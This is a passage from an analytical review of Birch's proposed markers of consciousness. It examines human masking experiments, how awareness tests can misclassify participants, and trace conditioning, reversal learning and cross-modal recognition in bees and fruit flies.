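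Birch doubts that the names were really unconscious. The experimenters excluded trials on which people reported a word resembling the hidden one, but someone might have consciously heard a faint sound without recognising it as a name. The experiment would then not show that people can associate two unconscious stimuli. Scott and colleagues repeated the analysis after also dropping every trial on which people thought they had heard or seen any word, and the result hardly changed. This does not fully answer Birch, since a person who heard only a faint sound could still truthfully say that she had heard no word. David Shanks and colleagues say that a test of awareness should cover the same information that people could be using in the task, and asking people about words does not test whether they heard a faint sound.

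A later experiment comes closer to answering him. It replaced names with sequences of four tones hidden in white noise, and professions with strings of symbols that were either symmetrical or not. The experimenters excluded any trial in which people said they had heard a tone sequence, which they could report without recognising a word. This was a better control for hearing, but the effect was weaker. It was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.029), which counts an effect in one direction only, and its Bayes factor of 2.05 is below the level of 3 that the researchers treat as substantial evidence.

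It is also puzzling that people learned from only two exposures to each pair, when 100 trials with masked arrowheads had no detectable effect. The different thresholds may explain this. Scott and colleagues used a subjective threshold, the point at which people believe they are guessing, though they may still be right more often than chance. The pale words stayed on the screen for 178 milliseconds on average, more than five times as long as the briefest arrowheads. The researchers chose this threshold because global workspace theory treats whatever people can report as conscious, and weakening the stimuli further would have made their test of the theory less sensitive. But people who report that they are guessing may have experienced something and merely lack confidence.

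Birch claims only that consciousness makes cross-modal learning easier, so we also need to know whether people learn better when they consciously perceive the stimuli. Scott and colleagues tested 60 more volunteers with loud names and black letters that stayed on the screen for about as long as the grey ones had. They found no significant learning effect, but the data were too imprecise to rule one out. People also responded faster and made more mistakes, probably because they were trying to anticipate the answer from pairs they remembered. The comparison that matters most for Birch's claim was therefore inconclusive.

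### Sorting people after the experiment

After an experiment, researchers often test how well participants could see the stimulus and analyse only those who did no better than chance. Travers and colleagues cite work by Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks showing that this procedure cannot establish unconscious processing. Awareness tests are noisy, so some people who can see the stimulus will do badly through bad luck.

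Suppose 100 people try to learn about a masked arrowhead and then guess its direction 24 times. Fifty of them see nothing and get 12 right on average. The other 50 glimpse it often enough to be right 70% of the time in the long run, which is 16.8 out of 24. The experimenter classifies anyone with 17 or more right as aware, since a person who is guessing reaches 17 only about 3% of the time. Here is what we should expect:

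| | See nothing | Glimpse the arrowhead |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as aware | 2 | 28 |
| Classified as unaware | 48 | 22 |

Nearly a third of the 70 "unaware" people can see something. If those who glimpse the arrowhead learn enough to change their response times by 30 milliseconds and the others learn nothing, the group's average effect will be about nine milliseconds, which looks like unconscious learning.

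The 22 people who were wrongly classified averaged about 14.7 correct answers. On a second test, they would average about 16.8, their true level, because bad luck had lowered their first scores. This is regression to the mean, in which scores selected for being low tend to rise when measured again. A longer test would misclassify fewer people. Plotting everyone's learning against their visibility score avoids a cut-off, but noise in the scores flattens the line. If most people can see a little, those who score at chance may then still seem to have learned.

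Scott and colleagues excluded individual trials and rarely whole people, but their method is open to a similar error. They accepted a display time once a volunteer had reported guessing six times in a row. Someone who could recognise the word on one trial in five would still give six such reports in a row about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A second run of six trials, and further cuts to the display time whenever someone noticed a word, made this error less likely.

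The error produces false signs of learning much more easily than it hides real learning, so it casts more doubt on positive results than on negative ones. In the second arrowhead experiment, 7 of the 14 people with masked cues could tell the direction better than chance. As Travers and colleagues point out, any awareness among them should have made learning more likely, but no learning appeared.

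Ideally, an experimenter would show all participants the same faint stimulus and compare the trials on which they saw it with those on which they did not. This keeps the stimulus fixed, as Birch's hypothesis requires, but the experimenter must sort trials by participants' reports, which are noisy. Making the stimulus brighter or longer in one condition avoids the sorting but changes the signal. The two kinds of experiment would be more convincing together than alone, because they are prone to different errors.

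### Learning which action pays

Instrumental conditioning, which Browning and Birch later added to the cluster, has been tested more thoroughly. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues showed people masked symbols. Pressing a button after one symbol won money, and pressing it after another lost money. People learned to press more often after the winning symbol, though they could not consciously tell the symbols apart. Travers and colleagues suggest that people learned about these symbols, but not about masked arrowheads, because they were aware of their own button presses and of the money.

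Later experiments have cast doubt on the original finding. In one pair of experiments, the first repeated the task with a more sensitive design, and the second used flash suppression so that the symbol, the action and the reward could overlap in time. Both found evidence that participants did not learn. Another team adjusted visual noise to each person's threshold of perception and found no evidence of instrumental conditioning after excluding any contribution from conscious perception.

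Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, explain why this ability might depend on consciousness when simpler ones do not. Researchers have demonstrated simple forms of conditioning without awareness, but according to several theories, more complex processes need conscious access. To choose the right action, a person has to connect a symbol, a movement and a later reward, which involve different brain systems. A heart-rate study by Skora et al. supports this. People's hearts normally slow briefly after an error. In the study, this happened when people consciously saw the symbols but not when the symbols were hidden. People seem not to have unconsciously learned what the hidden symbols were worth, since their bodies did not respond to a wrong choice as an error.

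The most recent work extends the claim to habits, responses that a stimulus triggers even when the person no longer wants the outcome. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, conclude that habits too depend on consciously perceiving the stimulus. Although surprising, this is consistent with the usual view that habits run without conscious thought. A driver in conversation can stop at a red light without thinking about it while still consciously seeing the light.

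Human evidence currently supports instrumental conditioning better than cross-modal learning as a marker of consciousness, because several experiments that hid the stimulus in different ways agree. It would still be a poor marker if researchers defined it broadly enough to include the spinal cord's learned avoidance, since the human experiments concern learning which of several signals calls for an action. Their results are relevant only to animals that can learn this too.

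## Trace conditioning in honeybees and fruit flies

Honeybees and fruit flies can both learn that a signal predicts an event several seconds after the signal ends. Most researchers would call this trace conditioning. But in the human evidence that Birch relies on, people also learn when to respond, and the main experiments on bees and flies do not show that the insects learn how long the gap is.

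The first experiments used colours and free-flying honeybees. In the early 1930s, as Dylla and colleagues recount, Opfinger found that bees learn the colour they see while flying up to a feeder better than the colour they see while drinking. In later versions by Menzel and Grossmann, the colour was visible only during the approach, and the researchers recorded which colour the bees preferred on later landings. This kind of learning would be useful to a foraging bee, since a flower looks different from a distance than it does from the landing spot. But a bee in free flight partly controls the timing, because it decides how fast to approach. Experimenters can set the gap between stimulus and reward more precisely with a harnessed bee and a puff of odour.

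### Half a second of odour

Szyszka, Demmler and colleagues (2011), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a trace group of harnessed bees the odour nonanol for half a second, then sugar four and a half seconds after the odour ended. A delay group smelled nonanol for six seconds and received sugar after five, while the odour was still present. In both groups, the sugar therefore began five seconds after the odour began. After six trials, about 72% of the delay group and 33% of the trace group extended the proboscis in response to the odour. Half an hour later, the figures were 70% and 39%.

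The researchers then varied the interval, always using half a second of odour. When odour and sugar began together, 69% of bees later responded to the odour. The response rate fell as the interval grew. The longest interval that produced a detectable memory was six seconds, which left a gap of 5.5 seconds between the end of the odour and the sugar. The next interval tested was ten seconds, so the true limit could be anywhere between the two. When the sugar came six seconds before the odour, no bee responded. A day after training, the bees remembered as well as they had after 15 minutes, even at the six-second interval.

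Bees learned to associate an odour with sugar after a single pairing, even with a gap of 4.5 seconds, whereas rabbits need several hundred trials of trace eyeblink conditioning. Because one pairing was enough, the odour must leave a trace from the start. With repeated training, an animal's brain might instead respond to the sugar earlier and earlier, until that response coincides with the odour, but on the first trial the animal has no reason to expect sugar.

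Bees could also learn across a longer gap after practice. They could not normally learn from one pairing at a ten-second interval, but they could if they had been trained ten minutes earlier with another odour at a five-second interval. Bees that had the same two trials in the opposite order learned only the five-second odour, so the first group was not just confusing the two odours. A first trial in which the odour and sugar began together did not help, so recent experience of any odour with sugar was not enough.

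Bees learned better when they received a puff of a different odour, citral, during the gap, two seconds before the sugar. This is surprising if they were keeping the first odour in mind by attending to it, because a second odour might be expected to distract them. Filling the gap also helps vertebrates learn. Szyszka and colleagues suggest that the extra odour made the sugar more noticeable. They also find the effect of practice reminiscent of attention, and think trace conditioning may involve higher-level processes that delay conditioning does not need. Their experiments are consistent with that idea but do not test it.

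### Fifteen seconds before a shock

Fruit flies can learn across longer gaps. In *Olfactory trace conditioning in drosophila* (Galili and Tanimoto, 2011), flies smelled an odour and received an electric shock after it had gone. When later tested in a T-maze, they avoided the odour even if the gap had been 15 seconds, and one trial was enough for them to learn this. Flies learned more slowly in trace conditioning than in delay conditioning, but with enough trials they reached the same level. The two kinds of memory faded at similar rates.

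| | Honeybees | Fruit flies |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | odour for 0.5 s | odour for 10 s |
| Event after the gap | sugar | electric shock |
| Longest gap learned, without special practice in bees | 5.5 s | 15 s |
| Final level compared with delay conditioning | lower | the same |
| Part of the odour that seems to start the trace | beginning | end |

Dylla and colleagues warn against reading too much into these differences between species, because the odours lasted for different times and a machine delivered them to the bees while people delivered them by hand to the flies. If the bee's trace starts when the odour starts and the fly's starts when the odour ends, the bee also has to wait longer relative to the fly than the gap in the table suggests, but the fly still manages the longer wait by either measure.

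Shuai, Hu and colleagues (2011), in *Distinct molecular underpinnings of Drosophila olfactory trace conditioning*, trained flies to avoid an odour that came many seconds before a shock to the feet. In ordinary conditioning, flies depend on an enzyme called Rutabaga, which is most active when an odour signal and a punishment signal reach a Kenyon cell together. Flies did not need this enzyme for trace conditioning, but they did need a receptor for dopamine, the chemical that carries the punishment signal. Mutants without the receptor failed to learn across the gap, and restoring it in the adult mushroom bodies alone repaired the deficit.

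Another protein, Rac, speeds up forgetting. When Shuai and colleagues blocked it in the mushroom bodies, flies got better at trace conditioning but not at conditioning in which odour and shock overlapped. Blocking it in the antennal lobes did not have this effect. An obvious interpretation is that Rac normally helps to clear away the odour's trace. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* similarly describes flies with deficient Rac as linking events that are further apart in time.

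These results seem to show that trace conditioning is a different kind of learning, not just a harder version of delay conditioning. But Dylla and colleagues point out that blocking Rac also improved delay conditioning when the odour was faint and flies learned poorly. Weak learning in general may use different chemistry from strong learning. Researchers could settle this by testing whether flies still need Rutabaga for a delay task that they find as hard as the trace task.

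### Where is the odour held?

Searches for the trace have mostly ruled out places where it might be. Szyszka and colleagues recorded from the projection neurons that carry odour signals out of the bee's antennal lobe, using a dye that reveals the rise in calcium when neurons fire. The neurons responded to an odour with one pattern of activity. After the odour ended, they changed to another pattern that lasted for many seconds and differed between odours, so it could in principle have been the trace.

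The researchers compared the patterns with the bees' behaviour. A bee trained on nonanol also responds to other odours, presumably more to those that smell more like nonanol to it. The bees responded more to odours whose patterns were more similar to the initial nonanol pattern (r = 0.9), but similarity to the later pattern did not reliably predict their responses (r = 0.6). With only five test odours, these correlations could easily differ by chance. Two other results strengthen the case. The later pattern had almost nothing in common with the initial one, and giving the bee sugar did not bring the initial pattern back. Galili and Tanimoto likewise found lasting activity in the fly's odour receptor neurons that did not fit what the flies had learned.

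The mushroom bodies are the next candidate, but their Kenyon cells respond only briefly to an odour. According to *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells*, calcium in these cells is back to normal by the time the shock arrives. In moths, Ito (2008) found that making the sugar overlap more with Kenyon cell firing made learning worse. So the trace is probably not continued firing in these cells.

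The odour trace might instead be a slow chemical change inside the neurons, as eligibility-trace models assume. *Calcium in Kenyon Cell Somata as a Substrate* proposes a more specific candidate, calcium in the Kenyon cells' bodies. In flies, after an odour has gone, this calcium still carries information about which odour it was. However, dopamine acts on the cells' axons, so something would still have to carry that information to where the punishment signal arrives.

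### Does the odour really go away?

Birch has two doubts about whether any of this learning is the ability his argument requires. The first is that some odour might linger during the gap, so that the animal would still be smelling it when the sugar or shock arrived. The experiment would then be delay conditioning with a fading signal.

This is a serious concern, because many odours stick to laboratory equipment. In her doctoral thesis, Galili says that earlier experiments on trace conditioning in flies had not controlled for leftover odour. She therefore tested whether flies could learn to avoid the odour left in the apparatus, and chose an odour whose residue they could not learn to avoid. Shuai and colleagues measured the odour in the air with a detector.

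Szyszka and colleagues built a device that produced odour pulses with sharp beginnings and ends, confirmed their timing with a detector, and used suction behind the bee to remove leftover odour. The projection neurons' initial response ended, on average, within a second of the end of the odour. This is a useful check because odour trapped on the antennae would also have prolonged the response.

In their behavioural experiments, bees learned from a single pairing when half a second of odour preceded a gap of 4.5 seconds, but not when six seconds of odour preceded the same gap. A longer pulse should leave at least as much odour behind, so if bees had been learning from the residue, they should have learned after the longer pulse too, unless they had become used to the smell by then. Together with the measurements, this makes lingering odour an unlikely explanation for the bee results. The colour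 experiments avoid the problem because a light leaves nothing in the air.

### Full and partial trace conditioning

Birch's second doubt, that insects may have only partial trace conditioning, is harder to answer. A bee could learn that an odour predicts sugar if the odour left a chemical residue in its brain that lasted long enough for the sugar to act on it. For full trace conditioning, the bee must also store the length of the gap between odour and sugar and later measure time against it.

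The human experiments concern full trace conditioning partly because a person who blinks too early will have opened her eye again when the puff arrives. Clark and Squire ignored early blinks, so a volunteer who had learned the association but not the timing would have scored badly. Their results leave open whether awareness matters for the association, the timing or both. People may need awareness for partial trace conditioning too, but these experiments cannot show this.

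Szyszka and colleagues checked whether their bees timed their responses to the sugar. After training in which odour and sugar began together, bees extended the proboscis an average of 1.3 seconds after the test odour began. After trace conditioning they took 2.0 seconds, still well before the sugar was due. The researchers attribute the delay to a weaker association, since bees also respond more slowly in harder tasks, and conclude that the bees either had not learned the timing or did not use it.

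Dylla and colleagues, who include Szyszka, later reinterpreted the same result and suggested that bees learn something about when the sugar will come. But they acknowledge that the bees' response times did not vary with the length of the interval. A bee that had learned the interval should respond later when it is longer, so the original conclusion seems better supported. Still, the result does not show that bees cannot learn the interval. A bee loses very little by extending its proboscis three seconds early, so it may do so even if it knows when the sugar is due.

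The T-maze provides even less information about flies, because a fly's avoidance of an odour does not show when it expects the shock. The fly experiments are therefore good evidence of partial trace conditioning, but almost no evidence for or against the full form.

### Can bees measure time?

Bees might still be able to time short intervals in other situations. In 2006 Boisvert and Sherry reported that bumblebees learned to expect a reward after 6, 12 or 36 seconds, judging by when the bees extended the proboscis. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the timing that Birch wants. Davidson, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, note that later work found no evidence of such timing in honeybees. That makes it risky to assume that honeybees share the ability, though it does not refute the bumblebee result.

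Davidson and colleagues describe the earlier work as showing that bees can track the time between or before rewards. Trace conditioning also requires the bee to start timing from an arbitrary signal that then disappears, and to learn that the signal predicts the reward.

In their own experiments, the researchers tested whether bumblebees can tell long flashes from short ones. Each bee chose between two flashing yellow circles, one with sugar solution in front of it and the other with bitter quinine. In the first experiment, one circle's flashes lasted five times as long as the other's (5 seconds and 1 second, or 2.5 seconds and 0.5). When the researchers replaced both liquids with water, the bees still preferred the circle that had signalled sugar. Their success rate, converted from the statistical model, was about 62%.

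A bee could have solved this task by choosing the circle that gave more or less light overall. In the second experiment, both circles were therefore lit for half of the time, but one flashed in bursts of 2.5 seconds and the other in bursts of 0.5 seconds. The bees again did better than chance, at about 58%. But the short flashes came more often, so a bee could have used their frequency instead of their duration. Davidson and colleagues argue that the bees probably used duration in both experiments, since frequency would not have helped in the first. This is the simplest explanation, but neither experiment rules out both total light and frequency. The effect was also small. Although 33 of the 41 bees chose correctly more than half of the time, only two had individual results that were statistically significant.

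Even if bumblebees perceive duration, the task did not require them to learn the length of an empty gap before a reward. They were judging how long a visible light lasted, and the light was still flashing when they chose.

Kheradmand, Richardson-Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Honey Bees Can Use Sequence Learning to Predict Rewards*, tested much longer delays. Free-flying honeybees visited two feeders, one marked with a star and the other with concentric circles. The sugar switched patterns after every visit, and visits were about five minutes apart. The 20 bees landed first on the correct pattern 58% of the time overall and 63% in the second half of their 32 visits. When both feeders had the same pattern, bees did no better than chance, so they were probably not smelling the sugar.

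This experiment is good evidence that honeybees remember recent outcomes for several minutes, but it provides little evidence about full trace conditioning. It may look like trace conditioning with a five-minute gap because an unrewarded pattern predicts a later reward, but both patterns were in view again when the bee chose. The bee had to remember which one had been rewarded last time and choose the other, so it did not have to associate a reward with something no longer present. There was also no fixed interval to learn, since the bee decided when to return.

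### How to test for the full form

A better experiment would train each bee with two odours, each lasting half a second. Sugar would follow one odour after a gap of two seconds and the other after a gap of five. The experimenters would vary which odour had the longer gap from bee to bee, then present each odour alone and film the proboscis for perhaps 15 seconds. A bee that had learned only the associations should respond to both odours soon after smelling them, whereas one that had also learned the gaps should respond most strongly about two seconds after one odour ended and five seconds after the other.

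The experimenters would need to rule out the explanation that Szyszka and colleagues gave for their slow bees, which is that a longer gap produces a weaker association. A weaker association might delay the response even if the bees had not learned how long the gap was. The experimenters could weaken the short-gap odour, or give it fewer trials, until bees responded to it no more often than to the long-gap odour. If bees still waited longer after the long-gap odour, a weaker association would not explain the delay. The experimenters could also change the long gap to a short one and see whether the bees responded earlier.

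Bumblebees may be more promising than honeybees, given Boisvert and Sherry's results. Experimenters could replace the odour with a brief flash of light and give sugar 6 or 12 seconds after it ends. That would remove the worry about residue and allow gaps long enough to make differences in timing obvious. They could also penalise early responses, for example by delaying the sugar whenever a bee extended its proboscis too soon, though the bee would then also be learning about its own actions. With flies, they would have to record individuals continuously instead of using a T-maze, to see whether a fly begins to escape or freeze shortly before the shock is due.

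## Reversal learning in bees and flies

Many experiments have shown that bees and flies can learn a single reversal, in which the experimenter swaps the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. The results are less consistent when the experimenter keeps swapping them. Bumblebees have improved from one reversal to the next, while honeybees have mostly got worse. Psychologists once used such improvement as a general measure of intelligence, but it matters less for Birch's argument than the speed of a single reversal.

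### One swap

Raine and Chittka (2012), in *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, let 90 bumblebees from six colonies forage one at a time among ten yellow and ten blue artificial flowers. At first only the yellow flowers held sugar solution. Once a bee had made at least 100 choices, the experimenters moved the sugar to the blue flowers. Eighty bees completed the second phase. Of the other ten, six never probed a blue flower and four stopped foraging.

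The researchers counted how many choices a bee needed to get 80% of the way from its starting error rate to its final one. After the swap, the average was 5 in the fastest colony and 33 in the slowest. The count began only when a bee first probed a blue flower, so these figures understate how long the bees took to adjust. Before that first probe, bees made an average of 15 or 16 choices in three colonies and 37 to 47 in the others. The whole adjustment therefore took very roughly 20 to 80 choices.

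Colonies that learned the first rule quickly also tended to reverse quickly (r = 0.87, though with only six colonies). In a separate experiment, 18 individual bees from a single colony showed the same pattern (r = 0.60). Raine and Chittka wanted to know whether fast learners are slower to change, and found no sign that they are. The correlations also suggest that a bee's speed at reversal depends partly on how quickly it learns about colours in general.

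Males and workers may differ too. Chow, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Male bumblebees (Bombus terrestris) are more active and behaviourally flexible than workers*, found that males made fewer errors than workers before mastering a reversed colour rule (p = 0.023). A male usually leaves the nest for good and has to feed himself, so being slow to change may do him more harm. But only 15 of the 69 bees reached the reversal, eight workers and seven males. When the researchers left out one worker with a great many errors, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

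The sexes were alike on the first trial after the swap, when 13 of the 15 bees chose the old colour. This is a perseverative error, in which an animal sticks to a rule that no longer works. Such errors can dominate early performance. In *Nicotine in floral nectar pharmacologically influences bumblebee learning of floral features*, untreated bumblebees were right on only 9% of their first ten choices after a swap, and then improved.

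### Repeated swaps

Mota and Giurfa (2010), in *Multiple reversal olfactory learning in honeybees*, trained 111 harnessed honeybees with two odours. Each bee had five trials with a rewarded odour and five with an unrewarded one, in mixed order. The experimenters then swapped which odour was rewarded three times, with another ten trials after each swap. After each swap, the bees as a group responded more to the newly rewarded odour by their third or fourth trial with it. But they did this less well with each reversal. The share responding to the newly rewarded odour rose by 60 percentage points in the first reversal and by only 23 in the third.

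Individual bees differed greatly. At the end of the first two phases, 34 bees responded correctly to both odours. Another 42 had learned the first rule but not its reverse, mainly because they kept responding to the old odour. *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* similarly reports that about half of the bees that learned a first odour rule also learned the reversed one.

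The 34 successful bees declined even more steeply than the rest in the later reversals. Some of this was probably regression to the mean, because Mota and Giurfa had selected them for doing well in the first reversal. This selection does not affect the decline across all 111 bees, but full stomachs might have contributed to it. Each bee drank 40 to 60 microlitres of sugar solution over six and a half hours, and a honeybee's crop holds about 60. However, the bees' overall response rate did not change detectably within either of the last two phases, so they showed no clear sign of losing their appetite.

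Free-flying bees can unload at the nest between trials, which allows much longer training. In *Brain and Behaviour in Bumblebees (Bombus impatiens)* (2011), Strang had bumblebees choose between a box with a blue floor and one with a yellow floor. She filled the artificial flower in the correct box only after the bee had gone in, so the bee could not find the sugar by smell. The rewarded colour changed at the start of every session. Errors fell significantly over the first four reversals (p = 0.019) and over all nine in the bees that completed them (p = 0.009), although errors rose slightly towards the end. Strang and David Sherry published a study with this design in 2014.

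| | Honeybees (Mota and Giurfa) | Bumblebees (Strang) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 111 | 14, of which 7 completed every reversal |
| Task | two odours, in a harness | two colours, in free flight |
| Trials in each phase | 10 | 40 |
| Reversals | 3 | 9 |
| Change over successive reversals | weaker discrimination | fewer errors |

Sherry and Strang (2015), in *Contrasting styles in cognition and behaviour in bumblebees and honeybees*, suggest that the two kinds of bee differ because they forage differently. A honeybee can learn from its nestmates' dances where the good flowers are, whereas a bumblebee usually has to sample many kinds of flower itself, including poor ones. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in which sense they tested, how freely the bees could move and how many trials they included.

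The number of trials may be the most important of these. When Couvillon and Bitterman gave free-flying honeybees eight trials in each phase, the bees coped with four reversals. When the phases were cut to four trials and there were eight reversals, their performance fell towards chance. Lars Chittka had earlier given a single bumblebee 100 trials between reversals. It did badly at first, but by the eighth reversal it made only one error in the first eight trials. Strang, in *Bumblebees Are More Flexible Than We Knew*, likewise attributes her bees' success to having more time and experience with each rule.

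Testing honeybees in free flight with colours is not enough to make them improve over repeated reversals. Adrian Dyer and colleagues tested 32 free-flying honeybees on two colours, and by the third reversal the bees averaged 50% correct, which is chance. Practice has helped honeybees in one kind of experiment, in which Komischke and colleagues used four odours in overlapping pairs instead of repeatedly swapping the same two. Bees that had already been through reversals did better on the last one, but they might have learned what to do with each pair separately, without getting better at reversal. To establish a difference between the species, researchers would have to give both the same task and number of trials.

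### What improvement means

An animal that fully grasped the task would make only one error after each swap. It would keep choosing a colour as long as it found sugar there and change as soon as it didn't, a strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift. Psychologists call progress towards this "learning to learn", because the animal seems to have learned something about the task as a whole. Strang interprets her results this way, although her bees never reached the point of reversing after a single error. Sherry and Strang note that an animal that improves but falls short of this point may not have learned a rule for switching.

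The pattern of errors fits a simpler explanation. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first 20 trials after a swap, and most of it in the first ten. All 14 bees chose the old colour on the first trial after the first swap, but their first choices after each later swap were indistinguishable from chance. Over six trials, a bee that sticks with the old colour makes six errors, while one that chooses at random makes about three, so a bee can make fewer perseverative errors without having learned anything about swaps.

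Bees might start undecided because they have by then found sugar in both colours about equally often. Mota and Giurfa similarly suggest that their honeybees got worse because a bee combines the current rule with an average of its past experience of each odour, which gradually makes the two odours equally attractive. If so, the same process could produce both results. An undecided bee with five trials per odour has little time to settle on the right one, so it seems to be getting worse. With 40 trials, it has time to learn the new rule and seems to be getting better because it begins with fewer errors.

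By the end of the honeybees' first reversal, each odour had brought sugar on five of its ten trials. A bee that gave all those trials equal weight would have responded equally to both odours, but the bees as a group preferred the newly rewarded one, so recent trials must count for more. A bee with one memory that changes quickly but fades between sessions, and another that averages over several days, would behave much as Strang's bumblebees did. Nobody has shown that this explanation is right, but the possibility makes the bumblebees' improvement over nine reversals poor evidence that they understood the task.

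### What happens to the old memory

Fruit flies can also learn reversals. In the usual experiment, flies first smell odour A with electric shocks and odour B without them. The experimenter then pairs B with the shocks instead, and the flies come to avoid B when tested in a T-maze. Researchers know more about what happens to the old memory in flies than in bees, because in flies they can record from identified neurons and switch them on and off.

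Some dopamine neurons signal punishment to the mushroom bodies, and others signal reward. Li Yan McCurdy and colleagues (2021) worked out how these neurons respond when an odour that used to come with a shock arrives without one. The punishment neurons become less active, which allows a third group of neurons to respond more strongly to the odour and excite the reward neurons. The absence of an expected shock therefore has much the same effect as a reward, and makes the odour less repellent.

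This dopamine signal only partly overwrites the old memory. Johannes Felsenberg and colleagues (2018) studied extinction, in which flies smell the punished odour again without any shock. They found traces of both the original memory and a new, positive one in different parts of the mushroom bodies' output network, and the fly's behaviour depends on how the two combine. Forgetting also plays a part. Dong and colleagues (2016) found that mutant flies were poor at reversal because they failed to activate Rac, the protein that speeds up forgetting. A fly may therefore reverse by weakening the old memory as well as by forming a new one that opposes it.

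Honeybees seem to need their mushroom bodies to reverse a rule, but not to learn a first one. Mota and Giurfa describe an experiment by Devaud and colleagues, who injected a local anaesthetic into the mushroom bodies of bees that had already learned to tell two odours apart. The bees could no longer reverse the rule, but they could still learn a new rule about two other odours. The size of the mushroom bodies seems to matter less, since Strang (2018), in *Behavioural Flexibility in Bumblebees (Bombus impatiens)*, found no correlation between their volume and how well individual bumblebees reversed.

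### How much does a fast reversal show?

Using these results as evidence about consciousness requires comparing them with what the human experiments tested. When Travers and colleagues masked their arrows, they found no sign that people adapted within 100 trials to a change in the arrows' reliability. They did not test whether awareness helps people improve over a long series of reversals.

The comparable ability in insects is a single fast reversal. Bumblebees reversed within about 20 to 80 choices, and harnessed honeybees, as a group, after about four trials with each odour. By this standard both have the ability, and neither the honeybees' later decline nor the bumblebees' improvement makes one a better candidate for consciousness than the other.

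Requiring speed rules out some doubtful cases, such as the cats without a midbrain or forebrain that slowly learned a reversal. But a very simple learner can also be fast. Suppose a device estimates how much sugar each colour offers, raising the estimate when it finds more and lowering it when it finds less. If someone swaps the colours, the device will eventually reverse its preference without any special mechanism for doing so, and if each correction is large, this will take only a few trials. Nicola Mancini and colleagues (2019) found that even fruit fly larvae can adjust to a reversed odour rule after one trial.

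We should therefore expect bees to reverse in under 100 trials whether they are conscious or just correct errors unconsciously, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. In *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, Baran, Obidziński and Hohol (2025) similarly warn that seemingly flexible behaviour may come from specialised routines instead of general control.

A test with masking or distraction would be more informative. But experimenters would have to make reversal and initial learning equally difficult, since Chow and colleagues' bees made more errors learning the reversed rule than the original one.

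## Cross-modal recognition and learning in bees and flies

Bumblebees that have learned by touch which shape contains sugar can later pick out that shape by sight. Fruit flies trained with a colour and an odour together remember each one better than flies trained with that one alone. Birch's claim about cross-modal learning, the third ability in his cluster, is about learning that a stimulus in one sense goes with a stimulus in another. Neither result directly shows this, although both are often called cross-modal learning.

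| Ability | Example | Human evidence that awareness helps |
|---|---|---|
| Associating stimuli across senses | learning that a certain odour goes with a blue light | conflicting |
| Recognising one object by two senses | knowing by sight a cube that one has only touched | none among the experiments Birch cites |
| Remembering combined cues better | remembering a blue flower better because it also had a scent | none among the experiments Birch cites |

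The human evidence is weak even for the first ability, since the McGurk effect requires no new learning and the experiments with hidden names and professions suggest that people can form new associations unconsciously. Birch could add the other two abilities to his cluster if someone showed that people perform better at them when they consciously perceive the stimuli. Until then, finding those two abilities in an insect is weaker evidence for his purposes than it seems.

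### Cubes and spheres

In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020) trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by pairing one shape with sugar solution and the other with bitter quinine. Some bees learned in the light, with a transparent barrier that let them see the shapes but not touch them. Others learned in complete darkness, where they could only feel them.

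The researchers then tested the bees in the light or in the dark and measured how long they spent at each shape. Bees tested with the same sense they had trained with spent more time at the shape that had held sugar than expected by chance. So did bees that had to switch from touch to sight or from sight to touch.

A bee might also have found the right shape by smell, so the researchers cleaned the shapes and the testing area after training, according to Cosmos' *Bees are even smarter than we thought*. They also trained some bees in the dark without letting them touch the shapes. Those bees showed no preference when later tested in the light, so the others must have learned the shape by feeling it.

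In the published data, bees favoured the rewarded shape less strongly when they switched senses between training and testing than when they used the same sense for both (t = 3.11, p = 0.001). If sight and touch fed into a single record of the shape, we might expect bees to do equally well either way. But a bee trained in the light and tested in the dark also faces very different surroundings, which could weaken its performance whatever it remembers about the shape.

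### A picture or a feature?

Solvi and colleagues conclude that bees have "modality-independent internal representations" of shapes, meaning records that more than one sense can use. Lars Chittka went further, telling Cosmos that a smartphone can recognise a face without any awareness, but that the new results show bees can "conjure up mental images of shapes".

The experiment supports the first of these conclusions much better than the second. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees Solve a 17th-Century Psychological Puzzle*, the zoologist Ludwig Huber points out that a cube has sharp edges and a sphere does not. A bee could learn by touch that sharp edges mean sugar, and then look for edges without representing the whole object. It would still need some record of "edged" or "rounded" that both sight and touch can use, but that record would be much simpler than a mental image. Researchers could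 test Huber's suggestion with two objects built from the same small blocks in different arrangements. Both would have the same kinds of edge and corner, so a bee could tell them apart only by how the parts fit together.

The origin of the connection between touch and sight is also unclear. In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew shapes by touch, would recognise them by sight on first being able to see. Richard Held and colleagues came close to testing this in 2011 with five people treated for conditions present from birth, such as cataracts. Within two days of treatment, they could match objects by touch alone or by sight alone, but could not recognise by sight an object they had only touched. Three of them succeeded about a week later, although they had not practised the task.

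Chittka says that bees have solved Molyneux's problem, but Solvi's bees were not newly sighted. Birch told Scientific American that the bees may already have learned in the nest how straight edges and curved surfaces look and feel. If Held's patients could learn to match sight with touch in a week of ordinary life, the bees might have learned to do so before the experiment.

This objection weakens the claim that bees are born with a concept of shape, but it would help Birch's argument. His hypothesis is about learning, so a connection that bees had learned in the nest would be more relevant to it than an inborn one. However, nobody watched them learn it, so we don't know how long it took or whether disrupting their perception would have prevented it.

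### From scent patterns to visual patterns

A flower can smell stronger in some places than in others, so a bee could in principle learn how its scent is arranged. Lawson, Chittka and colleagues (2018), in *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, made artificial flowers from white discs with 24 wells. They put peppermint oil in eight wells, arranged in either a cross or a circle, and unscented oil in the rest so that the discs looked alike. One pattern came with sugar and the other with quinine. Of the 67 bees that began training, 41 learned the difference, after an average of 24 landings if the cross was rewarded and 31 if the circle was.

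The researchers then replaced the discs with unscented ones that had red dots in the same two arrangements, and recorded each bee's first ten landings:

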